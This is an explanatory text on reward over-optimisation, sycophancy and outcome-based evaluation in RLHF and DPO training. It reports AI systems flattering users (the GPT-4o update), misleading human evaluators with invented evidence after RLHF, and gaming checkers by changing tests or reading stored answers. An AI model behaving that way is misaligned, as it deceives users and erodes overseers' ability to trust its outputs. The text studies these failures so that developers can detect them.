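DPO has no separate reward model, but policies trained with it can still deteriorate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two variants with different loss functions, and tested each method at seven values of the coefficient that controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

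For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. Policies with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of an epoch and got worse during the rest of it. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation.

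The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially their formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not show which formula is right.

The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), in ranking held-out pairs is a poor substitute for a proxy reward curve. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO, the relation was weak and arose only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more useful. Developers therefore have to sample responses from several checkpoints, including some from early in the first epoch, and have an independent judge compare them.

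One cause is that DPO's loss barely constrains the probability of unseen responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. The dataset contains only A and B, and labelers have preferred each once. The loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally probable. A policy that writes each half the time meets this condition, and so does one that writes each 0.1% of the time and C the other 99.8%. Held-out pairs of A and B can't distinguish these policies, but a few samples from each policy would.

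In these experiments, the probabilities of the preferred responses fell during both the early improvement and the later decline, so a fall is not in itself a sign of failure. Researchers who want a full curve without paying labelers can use a gold reward model here too. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used one based on Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with 75.2% of validation labels and so only approximates human preference.

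### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A policy can pass a developer's usual tests and still have an obvious fault, as an update to ChatGPT showed. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and completed the release the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI, which changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

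OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. Results from offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

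The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably added to the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the rollback, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

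The A/B test was probably not independent of the new reward. Thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences both record whether a user likes a response at the time, so a model trained to please users would tend to do well on both. The company has not published reward and quality curves for the update, so it is unclear whether quality had peaked earlier in training, as in the experiments above, or whether the new mixture of rewards lowered it from the start. Testing each change separately could not have settled this either, because the fault seems to have come from combining them.

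OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, check more carefully that models follow its published behaviour guidelines, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before launch. Comments can reveal faults that thumbs-up ratings don't show, but users who volunteer for early versions may not resemble those who turn to ChatGPT for personal advice, a use that OpenAI said it had underestimated.

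## Comparing every stage with authoritative outcomes

When a policy pleases labelers who are wrong, no test based on their preferences will reveal the error. Suppose a policy answers tax questions confidently but often incorrectly, and most labelers prefer its answers to correct ones with caveats. Labeler agreement, the reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's win rate can all be high. New labelers with the same habits would confirm the result, much as users in OpenAI's A/B tests liked the GPT-4o update. Evaluators can find the errors only by checking the answers against the tax rules.

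An authoritative outcome is a result determined independently of labelers' preferences, for example by an answer key, a test suite, an expert ruling or a measured event. Developers can use such outcomes to judge every stage by the same measure, correctness. They can count how often the demonstrations are correct, how often labelers and the reward model choose a correct response over an incorrect one, and how often the policy is correct before and after optimisation.

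### Answer keys, tests, rulings and events

All of these sources can be wrong. In QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, three to five people who read without a time limit determined each correct answer. The resulting answer key is still a human judgment, though made under much better conditions than a labeler's quick comparison. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that shares the key writers' misunderstandings can score higher.

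Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A wrong program passes if no test covers the inputs it gets wrong, and a correct program fails if a test expects the wrong result. Wrong expected results can be a severe problem when a language model writes the tests. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.8% accuracy for tests written by a 14-billion-parameter model, before any further training, on coding problems from the LiveBench benchmark.

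Experts disagree, and a persuasive response can sway them as it sways labelers. A panel should therefore settle the answer before reading any model's response. Measured events, such as whether a patient recovers, do not depend on anyone's opinion of the response, but chance affects them. If 70% of patients recover after following one model's advice and 60% after following another's, developers need about 350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers also have to wait for the results, and they get them only for advice that people followed.

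Some requests have no authoritative outcome. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as examples where several results may be valid. Replacing labelers with a poetry expert would not make a judgment about a poem authoritative, since it would still be a preference. Developers can still check parts of a response. A request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career has no answer key, but if one idea recommends a particular course, developers can check whether the course exists.

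### Human approval and correctness after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness on the same outputs, before and after PPO. On QuALITY, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, the policy wrote a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own inputs. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers for QuALITY and 10 students with programming experience for APPS. They didn't know which model had produced an output, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

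The QuALITY policy was trained in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For APPS, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

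| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points in correctness for the Chatbot Arena run. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

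Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors with the trained policy than with the fine-tuned model, and reduced effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Their comments suggest that the fine-tuned model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, whereas the trained policy defended wrong answers consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluator's tests. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the fine-tuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

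Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

The policies were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since raised a serious objection to the experiment, based on its code. The code cut the QuALITY passages to a few hundred tokens, which left 86–88% of the questions without the information needed to answer them. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. About a third of the APPS prompts were also incomplete. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full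 passage in the Chatbot Arena setting, and made some other changes, PPO raised correctness from 49% to 72%.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The original paper presented the setup as standard practice but mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld passage.

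The objection weakens one half of the result, the flat correctness on QuALITY. A policy that can't see the passage can't learn to answer correctly, so this finding is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the prompt usually contains what the policy needs. But the evaluators did have the passage, and they accepted far more wrong answers after training. The critics did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the repaired policy's remaining errors are also more convincing. Even if they are, the policy could mislead people less often overall, because its wrong answers fell from 51% of the total to 28%. If evaluators accepted 47% of them before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that misled them would fall from 24% to 20%.

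*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar divergence with different measures. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On a benchmark about marketplaces, all four kinds of misleading language measured became more frequent, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). On political questions, the increases were between 4.1% and 9.8%.

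### Preference for sycophantic answers

Labelers' mistakes matter most when they favour one kind of response, as when crowdworkers missed factual errors in assertive answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for responses that agree with the user. They used a language model to describe 15,000 response pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF by 23 features, then used a regression to predict the labelers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

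"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared human and reward model preferences on 266 misconceptions. Each misconception came with a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic response that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

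The comparison was uneven because each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 according to another reward model, while the short correction gave no details. The 95% therefore partly measures a preference for polish. Best-of-n sampling tests more directly what the reward model missed. For the hardest misconceptions, a reward that always prefers the truth found a truthful response among 4,096 samples about 75% of the time. The Claude 2 reward model selected a truthful response only about 25% of the time, so for around half of these misconceptions, the samples included a truthful response that it did not select.

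These results concern models from 2023, and even in those models optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. During Claude 2's RL training, the policy became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat a user's mistakes, but best-of-n with the same reward model made another policy less likely to repeat mistakes. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. Sharma and colleagues did ask crowdworkers to choose between responses, but the crowdworkers were not users who held the misconception, and someone who believes a false claim may like agreement more than a bystander does.

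*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), explains why the effect can go either way. Let p be the starting policy's probability of agreeing with a user's false belief. For the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty, the change in that probability is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the average over correcting ones, Z is the average over all responses, and β is the KL coefficient. Suppose agreeing responses score 1.0, corrections score 0.5, and β is 0.5. A policy that agrees 40% of the time will then agree 64% of the time. One that agrees 1% of the time will do so only 2.7% of the time, because it rarely produces the behaviour that the reward favours.

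The average reward can mispredict whether strong optimisation will make agreement more common. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3. Under light optimisation, with β at 10, m₁ is 1.03 for agreement and m₀ is 1.05 for correction, so agreement becomes slightly rarer. Under strong optimisation, with β at 0.5, m₁ is 41 and m₀ is 2.7, and the charming response dominates. Passing an outcome test after light optimisation therefore doesn't guarantee passing it after stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues found such differences in reward to be common in their experiments. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from rising above the starting policy's level.

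Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent stage-by-stage test, reported in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave 13 checkpoints from five model families multiple-choice questions with known answers, with and without a claim that another option was correct. For questions the model had answered correctly, they measured its lead and how much the claim reduced it. The lead is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the correct option to its probability for the suggested one.

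Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to the correct option and 20% to the suggested one, a log-odds lead of 1.1. A claim that reduces the lead by 1.5 changes the model's answer. After post-training, the probabilities are 96% and 2%, a lead of 3.9, so the same claim no longer changes the answer. Counting changed answers would suggest that training had made the model less sycophantic, when it had only made the model more certain. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They also found that base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's.

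The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had a different origin. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. The Tülu 3 family gave way most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave way more often after each stage. Preference training therefore cannot be the only source of the behaviour, and replacing the reward model would not have removed the part that Tülu 3 acquired in SFT. The main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so the rates may differ for current frontier models.

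### Medicine and law

Medicine and law suit this comparison because a persuasive mistake can do serious harm and experts can often determine the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and others that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Those responses fail an expert standard, but the finding does not show whether people preferred them to a correction. The legal run in *Better Call Reward* compares a reward with an answer key, not with what clients or lawyers would have preferred. QuALITY remains the clearer case because approval and correctness, as adjudicated by untimed readers, were measured on the same outputs.

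A medical version would need clinicians' rulings and patients' preferences on the same pairs of responses. Clinicians would first agree on what a safe answer to each question must contain, then rule on the responses. Patients would choose between the responses without seeing the rulings. If they preferred the unsafe response in 90 of 300 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Developers could then check whether the reward model scored the unsafe response higher in the same 90 pairs, and whether training made unsafe advice more frequent or only more appealing.

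### A worked example with invented figures

In this invented example, developers set aside 1,000 questions with known answers and keep them out of all training. The people who write demonstrations answer 920 of them (92%) correctly. The developers then sample two responses to each question from the fine-tuned model. Both are correct on 400 questions, both are wrong on 200, and one is correct on the other 400, so 60% of the model's responses are correct.

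Only the 400 mixed pairs can show whether a judge recognises the correct answer. Labelers prefer the correct response in 160 (40%), and the reward model scores it higher in 156 (39%). The reward model still matches the labelers' choices on 340 of the 400 pairs, which gives it a ranking accuracy of 85% by the usual measure. After PPO, the policy answers 520 questions correctly, down from 600, while labelers' approval of its answers rises from 66% to 78%.

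The demonstrations are mostly right, so they are an unlikely cause. The reward model does about as badly as the labelers it learned from, so the fault was already in the labels. Using this reward model to select between two ordinary responses is enough to lower correctness, without any unusual behaviour from PPO. If the developers kept whichever of the two sampled responses the reward model scored higher, they would have 400 correct answers from the pairs in which both were right and 156 from the mixed pairs, or 55.6% of all pairs.

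Other faults would produce different patterns. The first row of this table is the example above, and the others are equally invented.

| Fault | Demonstrations correct | Labelers prefer correct response | Reward model prefers correct response | Policy correct, before → after | Approval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 92% | 40% | 39% | 60% → 52% | 66% → 78% |
| Demonstrations | 55% | 88% | 85% | 38% → 50% | 44% → 53% |
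| Reward model | 92% | 88% | 50% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% |
| Optimisation | 92% | 88% | 85% | 60% → 51% | 60% → 56% |

The first row is the only one where approval rises while correctness falls, because in the others the people judging the policy can mostly recognise a wrong answer. In the last row, the reward model does well on the starting policy's responses, yet training against it makes the policy worse. The developers should collect new mixed pairs from the final policy. If the reward model now prefers the correct response in only half of them, the policy is producing responses that the reward model can't judge.

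### Replacing one stage at a time

A pattern in the scores suggests where the fault lies, and the developers can confirm it by changing one stage, keeping everything before it the same, and rerunning everything after it. These results are also invented and continue the first example.

| Change | Reward model prefers correct response | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 52% |
| Labels corrected with an answer key | 84% | 71% |
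| Larger reward model, original labels | 41% | 53% |
| Best-of-16 in place of RL, original reward model | 39% | 53% |

The corrected labels come from a separate set of training questions with known answers, since using the 1,000 test questions would spoil the test. Only correcting the labels helps. A larger reward model learns the same bad labels slightly more faithfully, and best-of-16 selects the same attractive mistakes as RL. In the last row of the earlier table, where RL is at fault, even choosing the better-scoring of two responses would give 400 correct answers plus 85% of the 400 mixed pairs, or 74% in all, compared with 51% for RL.

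Replacing one stage at a time can miss the cause when two stages are faulty. If the labels are wrong and the reward model is also too weak to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, correcting either alone may change nothing. Developers who see no improvement from any single replacement should therefore try replacements in pairs before concluding that the cause lies elsewhere.

The critique of the QuALITY experiment applies this method, but incompletely. Chandna and colleagues moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, let the policy reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Correctness rose to 72%. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other two changes, correctness stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full passage. Even with the text missing, though, correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The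 new model or the added reasoning must have prevented that fall, but they did not test the two separately.

Wang and colleagues made the parts of a training system adaptable one after another and scored each part. On LiveBench, training the model that writes unit tests raised the accuracy of its tests from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's coding accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. Adapting the difficulty of the tasks as well raised test accuracy to 78.9% and coding accuracy to 43.2%. The policy's reward also included the final outcome of each attempt, which may be why much better tests helped so little. Because they added task adaptation after training the test writer, the results do not show how much it would have achieved without the better tests.

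### What verifiable rewards solve and leave open

A verifiable reward keeps the labelers' preference for agreeable or confident answers out of training. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, their programming evaluators also became better calibrated. The result was less satisfactory on QuALITY, where the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the policy had no incentive to improve its explanations. Evaluators often found these unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, so training a policy to be correct does not necessarily help people see that it is correct.

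Incomplete tests are the most obvious weakness. Suppose a wrong program has an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It passes two tests 64% of the time, but all 34 only about once in 2,000 attempts. Real tests are less independent, since a program that ignores an unusual kind of input will pass every test that leaves it out. Training also favours wrong programs that pass the tests. The APPS policy learned from two simple tests and became better at passing evaluators' simple tests, which it had never seen. Developers should keep a separate, more thorough set of tests for evaluation and compare the pass rates on the two sets during training.

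A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. In the reproduction of the QuALITY experiment with its original faults, the trained policy chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions. With two options, this earns full reward about half the time, regardless of the argument given. In the experiment with corrupted demonstrations, it was also unclear whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. More answer options, or several versions of a question with different numbers, make lucky answers rarer. Checking the reasoning itself usually requires a person or another model, so the evaluation again depends on a judge who can be wrong.

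*RLAnything* combines the two kinds of judgment. For each step of an attempt, the reward is

R = O + (λ / m) Σⱼ Sⱼ

where O is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and each Sⱼ is one of m judgments of the step by a generative reward model, also 1 or −1. With λ at 1, a step that all three judgments call good earns 2 in a successful attempt and 0 in a failed one. The reward model in turn earns R × Sⱼ for each judgment, so it learns to agree with the outcome and with its own other judgments. If all three judgments condemn a step in a successful attempt, R is 1 − 1 = 0, and the reward model receives no correction. It may have been right, because a successful attempt can contain a bad step, but if it was wrong, the formula gives it no reason to change.

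On household tasks in a text-based game, this method raised the share of steps that the reward model judged correctly from 47.0% to 56.4%, while the policy's success rate rose from 39.0% to 60.2%. The policy could therefore improve substantially even though the reward model still misjudged more than two-fifths of individual steps.

The policy may also satisfy the checker without doing the task, for example by changing the tests or reading a stored answer. Shapira and colleagues call a systematic bias in a verifiable reward a specification failure, because a correct checker would have distinguished good results from bad ones. The same problem affects evaluation. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from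 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Developers therefore need to check automatic passes. They can have people read the full record of what the policy did in a random sample of passing attempts and count how many succeeded legitimately. If 12 of 200 did not, about 6% of the passes are false, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. Developers should repeat the count at later checkpoints, when false passes may be more common.
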